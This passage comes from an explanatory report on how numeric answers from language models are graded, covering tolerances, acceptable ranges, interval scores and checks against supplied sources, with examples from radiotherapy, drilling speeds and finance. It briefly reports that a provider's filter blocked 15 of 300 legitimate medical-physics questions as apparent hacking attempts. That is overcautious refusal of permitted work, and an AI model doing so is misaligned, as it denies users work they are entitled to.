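| Radioactive decay | 0.817% | 0.50% | 1.317% | 2% |
| Dose from a source inside the body | 0.168% | 0.50% | 0.668% | 2% |

Input changes have the largest effect on answers to the radioactive decay questions. Some of these questions ask how long a sample took to decay from one activity to another, and the answer is very sensitive to both values when they are close. Suppose the activity of a sample with a half-life of six hours falls from 110 to 100 units. The formula gives 49.5 minutes. If the starting activity were 1% higher, at 111.1 units, the answer would be 54.7 minutes, or 10.4% more. For a sample whose activity falls by half, the same 1% increase changes the time by only 1.4%.

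Setting one tolerance for each type of calculation also has this weakness, because the 2% applies to every decay question, including those that don't magnify errors. Yang and Wang's rule avoids this by setting a tolerance for each answer.

The procedure gave a tolerance of 1% for the dose from a source inside the body, but Nusrat widened it to 2% because the procedure had ignored the rounding of calculated distances. In the hardest of these questions, the model has to calculate several distances and may round them before going on. Rounding every distance changed the dose by up to 1.0% in 10,000 simulated questions. The other tolerances assume that the model keeps enough digits in its intermediate steps, but Nusrat didn't check whether it does. The procedure leaves whole numbers and table entries unchanged, and because it uses a 99th percentile, correct answers can differ by more than the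 tolerance in some questions.

Even so, this is the best justified of the tolerances here, because readers can repeat and question each step. Someone who thinks an input change of 0.05% is too small can repeat the calculation with 0.1%.

### Scores on the medical physics test

Nusrat gave the test to 12 models in October 2026, without tools such as a calculator or code. Ten of them answered 600 calculation questions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 300 because they cost more to run.

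| Model | Type | All calculations correct | Hardest level correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 89.0% | 79.0% |
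| gpt-oss-120b | open | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 84.8% | 65.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 76.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 33.3% | 12.5% |

The best models are close to perfect even with tolerances of 0.5% to 2%, so graders don't need a generous tolerance to make up for weak arithmetic. The grader marked only nine answers from the top four models wrong. Three were tenfold decimal errors, which any of the tolerances above would catch, and four reflected problems in the questions and answer key. The other two involved a missing correction and a reference temperature from a different protocol.

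Claude Fable 5.1's score is misleading because its provider's filter blocked 15 of the 300 questions, apparently misclassifying them as hacking attempts, and another 11 answers stopped almost at once. Of the answers it completed, 98.5% were correct.

All five open models scored below all seven closed ones, but the test left out some of the strongest open models because of their cost. One of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got all 60 questions right in a trial run. Small differences in the table are also uncertain, because the scores of the five cheapest models fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points when Nusrat ran them a second time.

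### Mistakes that a tolerance hides

A tolerance wide enough to accept rounding differences also accepts any real mistake of the same size. In one of Nusrat's sample questions, the model must calculate how much beam a machine should deliver, measured in monitor units. The correct answer is 307.7.

The machine is calibrated for a point 101.5 cm from the radiation source, while the target in the patient is at 100 cm. Radiation gets weaker with the square of the distance, so the dose at the target is higher by a factor of (101.5 ÷ 100)², or 1.030. Omitting this correction gives 317.0 monitor units, 3.0% too many. That answer fails under the test's 1% tolerance but would pass under the customary 5%.

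Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in 19 of 20 questions of this type, and some of its answers stated that no correction was needed. With more time to reason, it still omitted the correction in 14 of 20. The omission made the result 3.0% to 6.5% too high, depending on the beam energy, so an evaluator using a 5% tolerance would have accepted the same mistake for some beams and rejected it for others. If a clinic used these numbers without checking them, every patient treated this way would get too much radiation.

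Even with the tighter tolerances, the grader accepts some wrong answers. Nusrat listed 97 errors that a physicist might make and simulated each one at every level where it applies, giving 180 combinations of error and level. In 107 of them, the grader rejected the wrong answer every time. When an error typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader caught it in 71% to 100% of cases. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, the grader caught the error in at most 48% of cases.

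The grader never caught two of the errors in beam calibration. Each leaves out a small required correction, one for the polarity of the voltage on the radiation detector and the other for the device that reads the detector. In a sample question, the corrections are about 1.0022 and 0.9984, so leaving out either one changes the answer by about 0.2%, well within the 0.5% tolerance. Leaving out both changes it by less than 0.1%, because they nearly cancel, so a model that skipped both could end up closer to the reference than if it had skipped one.

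In some of GPT-6 Luna's calibration answers, two errors canceled in this way. As Nusrat points out, a correct final number doesn't prove that the model followed the protocol. The test therefore also includes questions in which the model checks a colleague's worksheet. Every mistake planted in the worksheets is large enough to push the result outside the tolerance.

A tolerance can also be too wide for the range of answers in a test. At the hardest level of beam calibration, the correct answers are so similar that a program giving the same number every time would pass 29% of the questions, even with a 0.5% tolerance. In the rest of the test, the best constant answer passes at most 8%. Getting 6 of 20 calibration questions right is therefore little evidence that a model can do the calculation.

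### How wide a tolerance should be

A tolerance can accept a wrong answer when nearby values have different meanings, as drill sizes do. GPT-4o's answer for the No. 82 drill, 0.0120 inch instead of 0.0125, was the diameter of the No. 83. The error is 4%, so a 1% tolerance would reject the answer, but a 5% tolerance would accept it and the wireless bands would give it 0.9 of a mark. Düzkar's rule would also accept it, since both numbers are far smaller than the fixed margin of 0.5.

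Larger drills are closer together in relative terms. Eight drills, from No. 4 to No. 11, have diameters within 5% of the No. 7 drill's 0.2010 inch. Even a 1% tolerance would accept the No. 8 drill's 0.1990 inch, which is 0.995% smaller. A drill's diameter is defined rather than calculated, so the evaluator should allow only for how many digits the answer gives.

The tolerance for a calculated value has to be larger than the differences that can arise without a mistake, which come from uncertainty in the reference, rounding error in the inputs multiplied by the conditioning factor, and rounding of intermediate steps and the final answer. The tolerance also has to be smaller than the effect of the smallest mistake the evaluator wants to catch, and smaller than the gap to the nearest value that means something else. It should be small compared with the spread of correct answers across the test.

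Sometimes no tolerance meets all of these conditions. In beam calibration, harmless differences can add up to 0.302%, while leaving out the polarity correction changes the sample answer by only about 0.2%. Any tolerance tight enough to catch that omission would also reject some correct answers. The evaluator can reduce the harmless differences by asking for more digits in the inputs and the answer, or check the model's working for the correction.

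## Falling inside an acceptable range

Some technical questions have no single correct number. A good cutting speed depends on the metal, the tool and how long the tool should last, and several speeds can work equally well. An answer key with one value per question therefore marks many good answers wrong.

A few quantities have official ranges, such as the federal limits for a 1/4-20 hole, but cutting speeds usually don't. Machinists start from a published figure and adjust it. According to HSMWorks' guide, they judge by the shape and color of the chips, the sound of the cut and the machine's power meter.

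### Seven answers about one steel

In one machining question, Hoang and colleagues ask what cutting speed to use when drilling 4140, a common low-alloy steel. Cutting speed is how fast the drill's outer edge moves past the metal, measured in surface feet per minute. The reference value is 90, the figure in Autodesk's guide.

All seven models gave a range as their baseline answer. An evaluator could score these answers by any of three numerical rules. The first requires the single number 90, the second requires the midpoint of the range to be within 10% of 90, and the third requires the range to contain 90.

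| Model | Answer (feet per minute) | Midpoint | Exactly 90 | Midpoint within 10% | Contains 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50–300 | 175 | no | no | yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60–120 | 90 | no | yes | yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25–35 | 30 | no | no | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70–120 | 95 | no | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40–60 | 50 | no | no | no |
| GPT-4o | 70–100 | 85 | no | yes | yes |
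| GPT-4o mini | 60–100 | 80 | no | no | yes |

Depending on the rule, zero, three or five answers are correct. The hallucination rate on this question, measured against the reference value, falls from 100% to 29% even though the answers do not change. GPT-4o mini fails the midpoint rule by one foot per minute.

Qwen's answer, which looks like the worst of the seven, may be a correct number with the wrong unit. Ninety feet per minute is 27.4 meters per minute. If Qwen's range of 25 to 35 were in meters per minute, it would equal 82 to 115 feet per minute, an ordinary answer. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, since Qwen gives the unit as feet and doesn't mention meters. Another possible explanation depends on how hard the steel is.

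### What the question leaves out

The question doesn't give the hardness of the steel or the material of the drill, and both matter a great deal. Heat treatment can make the same 4140 much harder. *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* (2020) explains that a harder metal heats the tool more at a given speed, so the machinist has to slow down to keep the tool from failing.

Industrial Press' *Machinery's Handbook 27th Edition* (2004) lists speeds for drills made of high-speed steel, a tool steel that stays hard when hot. The table below shows its speeds for ordinary 4140 steel and for a free-machining version, which has added sulfur to make it easier to cut. Brinell hardness is a scale based on the size of the dent that a hard ball leaves in the metal.

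| Ordinary 4140: Brinell hardness | Feet per minute | Free-machining 4140: Brinell hardness | Feet per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175–225 | 75 | 175–200 | 90 |
| 225–275 | 60 | 200–250 | 80 |
| 275–325 | 45 | 250–300 | 55 |
| 325–375 | 30 | 300–375 | 40 |
| 375–425 | 20 | 375–425 | 30 |

The study's reference value of 90 appears in this table only for the softest free-machining steel. For ordinary 4140, the listed speeds run from 75 down to 20. Qwen's range of 25 to 35 includes the 30 listed for hard ordinary steel, so we can't tell from the printed answer alone whether it is a unit error, a reasonable speed for an unstated condition, or a bad guess.

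Two other models did state their conditions. GPT-4o gave 70 to 100 for annealed (softened) steel of about 150 to 200 Brinell and a high-speed steel drill, a range that includes the handbook's 75. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave 40 to 60 for the same type of drill in hardened steel. That agrees with the handbook's 60 and 45 for moderately hard steel but is too fast for the hardest. Flash-Lite's answer fails all three scoring rules, although it is one of the more careful answers.

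The drill's material makes an even larger difference. Carbide is harder than high-speed steel and withstands more heat. For drills with coated carbide inserts in the softest ordinary 4140, Industrial Press lists 410 or 685 feet per minute, depending on the feed (how far the drill advances per turn). The toolmaker Ingersoll (2025) recommends 164 to 328 feet per minute for one line of its drills in unhardened low-alloy steel of 200 Brinell, so even the slowest of these speeds is well above 90. *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* recommends running a plain carbon steel drill at about half the speed of a high-speed steel one.

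HSMWorks' guide doesn't specify a hardness or a drill material for its drilling speed of 90. Its milling table lists speeds for 4140 of 70 with high-speed steel and 350 with carbide, so the drilling figure probably assumes high-speed steel. The guide tells readers to use the toolmaker's data instead whenever they can get it.

Cutting speed also depends on drill diameter. In a worked example for a different steel, *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* gives about 25 feet per minute for a 0.079-inch drill and about 130 feet per minute for a 4-inch drill at the same feed.

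Across all these conditions, the published speeds for drilling ordinary 4140 run from 20 to 685 feet per minute. Llama 3.1 8B's answer of 50 to 300, "depending on the drill bit type and desired finish", is therefore fairly accurate for the question as asked, but nearly useless to someone operating the drill.

A different single reference value would give different results. *Machining Speeds and Feeds*, a college shop sheet, gives 50 for 4140 with high-speed steel tools. If an evaluator used that value, only two of the seven ranges would contain it, one of them Flash-Lite's.

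### Containment

Containment is the simplest way to score an answer given as a range. The answer passes if the range includes the reference value. This rule gives credit to a model that correctly indicates a spread of good values.

A wider range can only help an answer pass under this rule. "Between 1 and 1,000 feet per minute" would pass for almost any drilling question, while "89" would fail if the reference value were 90. Developers who used this rule to train or select models would encourage vague answers.

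An evaluator can reverse the test by setting an acceptable range and requiring the whole answer to fit inside it. For high-speed steel drills in the softest ordinary 4140, Industrial Press gives a traditional speed of 75 feet per minute and two combinations of speed and feed, 75 feet per minute at 0.016 inch per turn and 140 feet per minute at 0.008 inch per turn. If the acceptable range is 75 to 140, a single answer of 90 passes, but all seven baseline answers fail. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fail only because their ranges start at 70.

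### Interval overlap

Interval overlap gives partial credit instead. It is the length that two ranges share, divided by the length they cover together. If the answer runs from a to b and the acceptable range from c to d, then

overlap = (min(b, d) − max(a, c)) ÷ (max(b, d) − min(a, c))

and the overlap is 0 if the ranges don't meet. Llama 3.2 3B's answer of 60 to 120 shares 45 feet per minute with the range of 75 to 140, and together they cover 80, so the overlap is 0.56. Identical ranges score 1. Researchers have used this measure to score models on spot-welding settings, which also have working ranges.

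Overlap lowers the score of an answer that is too wide or too narrow, but the score depends heavily on the acceptable range. The next table compares the seven answers with the soft-steel range above and with a range of 20 to 75, which covers the handbook's traditional speeds for ordinary 4140 at every listed hardness.

| Model | Answer | Overlap with 75–140 | Overlap with 20–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
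| Llama 3.1 8B | 50–300 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60–120 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25–35 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70–120 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40–60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 70–100 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60–100 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the best answer by one range and the worst by the other, and Flash-Lite goes from joint last to first. Both ranges come from the same handbook table, for the same steel and type of drill. The ranking here therefore depends more on which conditions the evaluator assumes than on the models' answers.

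The measure has two further problems. It doesn't separate near misses from distant ones, so 40 to 60 and 4,000 to 6,000 both score 0 against 75 to 140. It also gives 0 to any answer that is a single number, because a single number has no length. A model that answered "90" would get no credit for a speed within the acceptable range, and an evaluator whose key contains only single values can't use the measure.

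### The interval score

Statisticians faced a similar problem with forecasts. A forecaster who predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be between −50 and 50 degrees is nearly always right, but the forecast isn't worth much. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe an interval score that charges for both width and misses. For a range from l to u and a true value x,

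score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from x to the nearest end of the range, if x is outside it)

Lower scores are better. The symbol α is the allowed chance that the range misses the true value, so it is 0.1 for a range meant to contain that value 90% of the time. When α is 0.1, each unit of width adds 1 point to the score, and each unit by which the true value falls outside the range adds 20.

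Forecasters do best under this score by being honest. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of a 90% range by one unit. The extra width adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 20 if the true value is above the range. The change is therefore worth making only if the true value has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being above the range. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% range should.

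None of the seven models' answers included a confidence level, so an evaluator has to assume one. The table shows scores for three of the answers against 90 feet per minute, treating them first as 90% ranges and then as 50% ranges. For a 50% range, the penalty is 4 points for each unit by which the range misses that value.

| Answer | Width | Miss | Score at 90% confidence | Score at 50% confidence |
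|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 70–100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 50–300 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 40–60 | 20 | 30 | 620 | 140 |

GPT-4o's answer is clearly the best in both columns, which containment could not show. At 90% confidence, the very wide range beats the narrow one that missed, but at 50% it loses. The order switches at about 74%. An evaluator could avoid guessing the confidence level by having the question ask for a range with a stated level.

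This score works for single numbers. An answer of "90" scores 0, and "89" scores 20 at the 90% level, which is better than the score for GPT-4o's range.

A range can express uncertainty about one value or give a set of acceptable values. A forecaster's range expresses uncertainty about a value that will be observed later. A machinist who recommends speeds of 70 to 100 may be quite certain that every speed in that range works. The interval score penalizes width in both cases, even though the width of the machinist's range is part of the correct answer. The score therefore suits questions with one true value, such as a measured hole diameter, better than it suits recommendations.

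### Ranges that come from reading a figure

Even when a question has one true value, it may be impossible to read that value exactly from a figure. Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) therefore set acceptable ranges for answers in *MaterialFigBENCH*. The test has 137 materials science problems adapted from university textbooks, each with a figure that the model is supposed to need. They redrew the figures and replaced most material names with invented ones so that models couldn't rely on memory.

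One problem shows a straight-line plot of how quickly one metal spreads through another at different temperatures. The model has to find the activation energy from the slope of the line. An expert judged that a careful reader could put the height of the line at −12.7 to −12.8 at one point and −15.7 to −15.8 at another. The steepest and shallowest lines that fit these readings give the limits of the acceptable range, 185.7 to 198.5 kJ/mol.

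This is a good way to set a range because other people can check it. Repeating the calculation with the standard gas constant gives 185.1 to 197.8, so the published limits seem to be about 0.3% too high. A model that read the plot acceptably and got 185.3 would therefore fail.

The same problem also asks for a second quantity, found by extending the line far beyond the plotted points. Its acceptable range is 0.9 to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ square meters per second, so the top of the range is more than four times the bottom. The range for the activation energy extends only about 3% either side of its middle. Because the same small reading errors produce ranges of such different widths, no single percentage tolerance would suit both answers.

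Yoshitake and colleagues accept a single number only if it is inside the acceptable range. They accept a range if any part of it overlaps the acceptable range, unless the two only touch at an end. In their example, the acceptable range is 250 to 275, so an answer of 270 to 300 passes and 220 to 250 fails.

The passing answer has an interval overlap of only 0.10, and five sixths of its range is outside the acceptable range. A model that answered "285", the middle of the passing answer, would fail. The rule has the same weakness as containment, because a model can pass by giving a wider range. On the drilling question, with an acceptable range of 75 to 140, the rule would pass the same five answers that contain 90, including 50 to 300.

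When a figure shows the values needed for a calculation, Yoshitake and colleagues accept only the exact answer with suitable precision. They also require precision on a problem about the greatest load a metal rod can bear. GPT-4o typically answered 57,915 newtons and passed, because that rounds correctly to three significant figures. The more advanced o1 and GPT-5 answered 58 kilonewtons and failed, although the two answers differ by only 0.15%. It is hard to see why an engineer would reject 58 kilonewtons but accept 270 to 300 in place of 250 to 275.

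In Yoshitake and colleagues' main comparison, the best ChatGPT version was GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, which got 55.5% of the problems right, compared with 32.8% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both. The more lasting finding is that an answer inside the acceptable range didn't always come from the figure. On one problem about iron and an invented element X, every ChatGPT version got the right answer without the figure, by guessing that X was carbon and using remembered values.

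### The argument for a single setting

The main objection to accepting ranges is that a machine runs at one speed. Hoang and colleagues argue that wide ranges "shift decision work back to the user" and make results vary between operators and shifts. They write that a single value reduces setup time and the chance of picking a speed that ruins the finish or wears out the tool. They don't test this in a workshop, but the basic point is sound.

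The formula in HSMWorks' guide shows why. It converts a cutting speed into the number the operator enters:

revolutions per minute = 3.82 × cutting speed ÷ drill diameter in inches

For the 0.201-inch No. 7 drill, 90 feet per minute becomes 1,710 revolutions per minute. GPT-4o's range becomes 1,330 to 1,900, which an operator could work with. Llama 3.1 8B's becomes 950 to 5,700, which is too wide for an operator to choose a speed from.

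More than one setting can be right, even though a machinist needs only one. *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* gives two combinations of speed and feed for soft 4140 steel, assuming a 0.6-inch drill. The drill advances about 7.6 inches per minute at 75 feet per minute and a feed of 0.016 inch, and about 7.1 at 140 feet per minute and 0.008 inch. According to the handbook, such pairs should give about the same tool life, roughly 45 minutes for these drills. A machinist could reasonably use either speed, although the second is 87% higher. An evaluator with an answer key of 75 and a tolerance of 10% would reject 140.

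The example also shows that a setting needs a feed as well as a cutting speed. At 140 feet per minute, the handbook halves the feed. An operator told only "90 feet per minute" still has to choose a feed.

A single value is also risky when the conditions are unknown. With facts from the guide, all seven models answered 90 feet per minute, and none of the printed answers mentioned hardness or drill material, although GPT-4o and Flash-Lite had included both in their baseline answers. An operator with ordinary 4140 at 300 Brinell who followed the grounded answer would run a high-speed steel drill at twice the handbook's 45 feet per minute. Under the exact-match rule, all seven models went from wrong to correct, but Flash-Lite's answer got worse for that operator.

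The objection justifies marking down very wide ranges, but not using a single-value answer key for a question that omits the conditions. The best remedy is to put the conditions in the question. If it specifies a 0.6-inch high-speed steel drill, ordinary 4140 at 200 Brinell and a feed of 0.016 inch, the handbook's answer is 75 feet per minute, and an ordinary tolerance is enough.

Real users often leave out the conditions, so an evaluator may want to keep the question open. A fair answer key then needs a separate acceptable range for each common condition. The evaluator can ask the model for a starting value and the conditions it assumes, and check the value against the range for those conditions. If a model answers only with a range, the evaluator can measure what share of it falls inside the acceptable range. For an acceptable range of 75 to 140, that share is 90% for Gemini 2.0 Flash,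 83% for GPT-4o and 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. A single answer of 90 scores 100%, so the measure favors usable settings without requiring one particular number.

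## Being supported by the source the model was given

Under the last of the four views, a number is hallucinated when nothing supplied to the model supports it, even if the number is true. Unlike exact matches, tolerances and acceptable ranges, this view does not need an answer key.

This view suits numbers that come from only one source, such as the 0.0038 inch by which No. 7 drills cut oversize in one series of tests. If a model receives the table of test results and answers 0.0038, checking the table is enough to show that the answer is faithful.

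The check also takes little effort. A program can compare any answer with the supplied text while the user waits, and mark the figures that appear in both. The user then knows which figures match the source and which ones to look up. An answer key takes more work because an expert has to write it one question at a time, and nobody can write one for questions that machinists haven't asked yet.

A true number can reasonably be called a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, because a user can't tell whether the model remembered it correctly. GPT-4o gave 0.0120 inch for the No. 82 drill, which looks just as plausible as the correct 0.0125.

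### How the check works

A program extracts each figure from the answer, converts it to a standard format and unit, and searches for it in the supplied text. If the answer derives a figure by arithmetic, the program repeats the calculation.

The first step is to decide which numbers to check. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared numbers in papers written by AI agents with the agents' own result files. It skipped whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and figures with one significant digit, which match too many unrelated numbers. These rules are reasonable for research papers, but on machining questions they would skip a cutting speed of 90 feet per minute.

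A literal search for a number can easily miss it if the source writes it differently. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) tested retrieval on the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, where 14,269 numbers contain commas. A search for "48964.89" misses "48,964.89". The accounts also use two units, the lakh (100,000) and the crore (10 million), so 10,597.61 lakh and 105.98 crore are the same amount.

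The program has to compare units as well as digits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, had two language models read the records of vibration tests on a satellite's folded solar panels. In one run, Qwen-plus copied accelerations given in meters per second squared but labelled them g, a unit 9.81 times as large, so a limit of 65 g became 637.7 g. The text contained the digits 637.7, so a search for digits alone would have accepted the error, but the program also compared units and rejected it.

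Checking a number against its source also requires a rule for rounding. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept a match when the stored value rounds to the printed one, so 0.8749 in a paper matches 0.87487 in a file.

Answers that require arithmetic are harder to check. One of Tamang and colleagues' questions asks for the difference between two figures in the accounts, 48,964.89 and 18,942.94 crore. The correct answer, 30,021.95, doesn't appear in the document, so a literal search would find no support for it. It is fairer to accept a derived figure if the answer states the calculation, the inputs are in the text and the result is right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a program that does this for scientific papers. It performs eleven kinds of check, including totals, ratios and differences, and requires each number to come with a quotation of at least eight consecutive words that contains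 it.

The answer has to state its calculation, because a program that searched for any calculation that worked would accept many invented figures. A passage with 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing each pair once gives nearly 20,000 results that an invented figure could match by chance.

### Verified, bare and flagged numbers

Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers builds the check into the interface where the user reads the answer. Each record the model retrieves from a database has an identifier, and the model has to put that identifier in a tag around any number it takes from the record. A separate program compares the tagged number with the record and marks it as verified if the two match or flags it if they don't. A number with no tag gets no mark. Because the program adds the marks, a model can't make a number look verified by typing a check mark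 beside it.

Whoever runs the system chooses from four matching rules, and the table applies each to an example. The first value comes from Solatorio's demonstration, where the database gave Philippine growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412 percent.

| Rule | Value in the record | Number in the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5.69201612823412 | 5.69 | flagged |
| Rounded to one decimal place | 5.69201612823412 | 5.7 | verified |
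| Alias (the same value in another permitted scale) | 1,500 | 1.5 thousand | verified |
| Within a tolerance of 0.2, with a qualifying word | 5.69201612823412 | about 5.8 | verified |

In the demonstration, the model answered 5.69 percent and the program flagged it under the exact rule, which most readers would consider a false alarm. The rounding rule can be too lenient because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. At one decimal place, it would also verify 5.74, although the second decimal is wrong. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish a suitable rule with their data, such as exact matching for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

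The tag makes this check stricter than a text search, because the number has to match one particular record. But the program doesn't check the sentence around the number. If a model wrote that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7 percent and attached the Philippine record, the rounding rule would verify the figure, and the user would notice the error only by opening the record's details.

Solatorio states that a mark guarantees that a number agrees with a chosen source, not that it is true. He leaves derived values, such as ratios, to future work. The proposal includes proofs about the checking program but no measurements of how often models tag their numbers properly.

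### Support and accuracy side by side

Tamang and colleagues measured support and accuracy separately on the same answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, 51 questions about the Gujarat accounts, and tried several ways of finding the relevant text. They counted an answer as accurate if its figure was within 0.5% of the reference value after unit conversion, and as "grounded" if every figure in it appeared verbatim in text the system had retrieved or read.

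| How the system found text | Accurate | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| READ: the model searches for words and reads sections | 58.8% | 58.0% |
| BM25: ranks passages by the words they share with the question | 51.0% | 67.3% |
| Hybrid: combines shared words with similarity of meaning | 29.4% | 72.0% |
| The model makes repeated searches by meaning | 27.5% | 42.6% |
| One search by meaning | 15.7% | 47.9% |

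The hybrid system has the best support score but is only half as accurate as READ, so support alone is a poor basis for choosing a system.

Abstention explains some of the difference. The hybrid system declined to answer 12 questions that had answers, and a response can be grounded even if it doesn't answer the question. When the single search by meaning failed to find one of the two figures for the subtraction question, the model correctly quoted the other and explained that it couldn't do the subtraction. Every amount in that response is supported, but it doesn't help someone who needs the result.

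Applied literally, the definition also counts correct arithmetic as ungrounded. READ got four of the nine arithmetic questions right and the hybrid system got none. Counting READ's four correct answers as grounded could raise its support score to about 66%.

Splitting a document into passages can also separate a figure from its unit. In these accounts, the header that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. Without the header, a model can copy the digits correctly and still be wrong by a factor of 100 if it confuses lakhs with crores.

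The test used one document, and READ's developers wrote the questions. The accuracy gap between READ and BM25 could easily be chance, but the gap between READ and the hybrid system is too large for that.

### When the source contains no numbers

A support check is especially useful when the source has no suitable number, because the model should then give none. Li and Liu (2026) tested this in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* by having models summarize 240 financial texts. Half contained amounts, such as revenue in dollars, and the rest contained no amounts, though some had percentages.

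Li and Liu sort unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

| Level | Example | How a program looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | finds numbers with a currency and compares them with the source |
| 2. Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | extracts numbers without a currency and compares them with the source |
| 3. Covert-implicit | "revenue increased" | finds phrases that imply a quantity and looks for their key words in the source |

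They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model that is now well out of date, by training it further on specialized examples. One version learned from 1,000 examples of financial writing. Another also learned from 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculations. The table shows the share of summaries that the program flagged for unsupported amounts.

| Model | Level 1, no amounts in source | Level 1, amounts in source | Level 2, no amounts in source | Level 2, amounts in source |
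|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 11.7% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Trained on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% | 0% | 69.2% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |

Across all the texts, the last model's level 1 rate is 90.8%, although the abstract gives 98%.

One source text reported that a company's data center revenue grew 142%, but gave no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. Both trained models gave revenue of "USD 1.3 billion", with growth of 13% in one summary and 11% in the other. The trained models seem to have learned stock figures along with the style. The model trained on calculations included "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the source was about.

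Some of the rates reflect the program's mistakes. Li and Liu attribute the original model's 11.7% to dollar amounts that it had copied faithfully from real company reports. The zeros at level 2 are also misleading. Two people labelled a sample of the outputs and agreed on 73 level 2 cases. The program had missed 34 of them, 32 of which came from texts without amounts. The level 3 rates are even less reliable. The original model's is the highest, at 17.9%, mainly because the program flagged phrases such as "remained stable" that were in the source.

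These rates come from a financial study of one small model, so they don't predict how often a current model would invent a cutting speed. The test design applies better to machining questions. An evaluator can give a model a passage about drilling that contains no speeds, ask for a summary, and count the speeds in the summary. The evaluator can also look for the same figure in unrelated answers, which can reveal a memorized number without an answer key.

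The study also suggests that a model's skill at calculation is separate from its ability to hold back when it has no number to give. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, while the original model got none right. Yet adding finance questions and calculations to the training on financial writing raised the overall level 1 rate from 82.5% to 90.8%. A good score on a calculation test is therefore weak evidence that a model will hold back when it should.

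### A high support score in a factory

In *FactoryLLM*, Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied support scores to answers based on industrial manuals. They wrote 30 maintenance questions about a self-driving factory vehicle and the software that manages it. Each question needed information from both manuals, which total about 600 pages. Three open models answered using ten retrieved passages per question, and model judges scored the results from 0 to 1.

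| Measure | What it covers | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | whether the supplied passages support the answer as a whole | 0.88–0.95 |
| Faithfulness | whether the passages support each separate claim | 0.62–0.72 |
| Context precision | how many of the retrieved passages are relevant | 0.46–0.51 |

In the second row, faithfulness averaged 0.66 on the same answers as in the first row, so by this stricter measure about a third of the claims lacked support. This makes it hard to accept the conclusion Pulse and colleagues draw from the first row, that their system effectively prevents hallucination.

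Groundedness can be high even when retrieval is poor. If half of the retrieved passages are irrelevant and the model copies a setting from one of them, the setting counts as supported even if it is wrong for that machine. The test had no reference answers, so nobody measured whether the answers were correct.

These scores also do not separate numbers from other claims. An answer with nine supported statements and one invented voltage would have support for 90% of its claims, but the voltage could be the only part that matters to the technician.

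A supported answer can also be incomplete. One question asked which port a set of side-mounted lasers connects to and which software parameter handles their data. The answer named a connector from one manual and a safety commissioning procedure from the other. The manuals support both, but a procedure isn't a parameter, so the second half of the question seems unanswered.

### Supported but wrong, unsupported but right

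Suppose a model receives three lines of text. One is from Autodesk's chart, which misprints the 13/64-inch drill as 4.159 mm instead of 5.159 mm. The other two are from the 2004 edition of *Machinery's Handbook* and give speeds for drilling steel with a Brinell hardness of 190. The speeds are 75 feet per minute for ordinary 4140 and 90 for the free-machining version.

| Question | Answer | Supported? | Correct? |
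|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for ordinary 4140 | 75 feet per minute | yes | yes |
| Speed for ordinary 4140 | 90 feet per minute | yes, but for the other steel | no |
| Diameter of a 13/64-inch drill | 4.159 mm | yes | no |
| Diameter of a No. 7 drill | 0.2010 inch | no | yes |
| Diameter of a No. 7 drill | 8 mm | no | no |

A simple text search passes the first three answers and fails the last two, so it is wrong about correctness in three of the five cases.

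The 4.159 mm answer accurately copies an error in its source. Errors can enter a source in other ways too, and some databases disagree with experiment. In the Gujarat accounts, the program that converted the PDF to text separated a decimal point from its digits, so an interest rate of 11.00 percent became 1100. The converted text would fully support an answer of 1100 and provide no support for the true rate.

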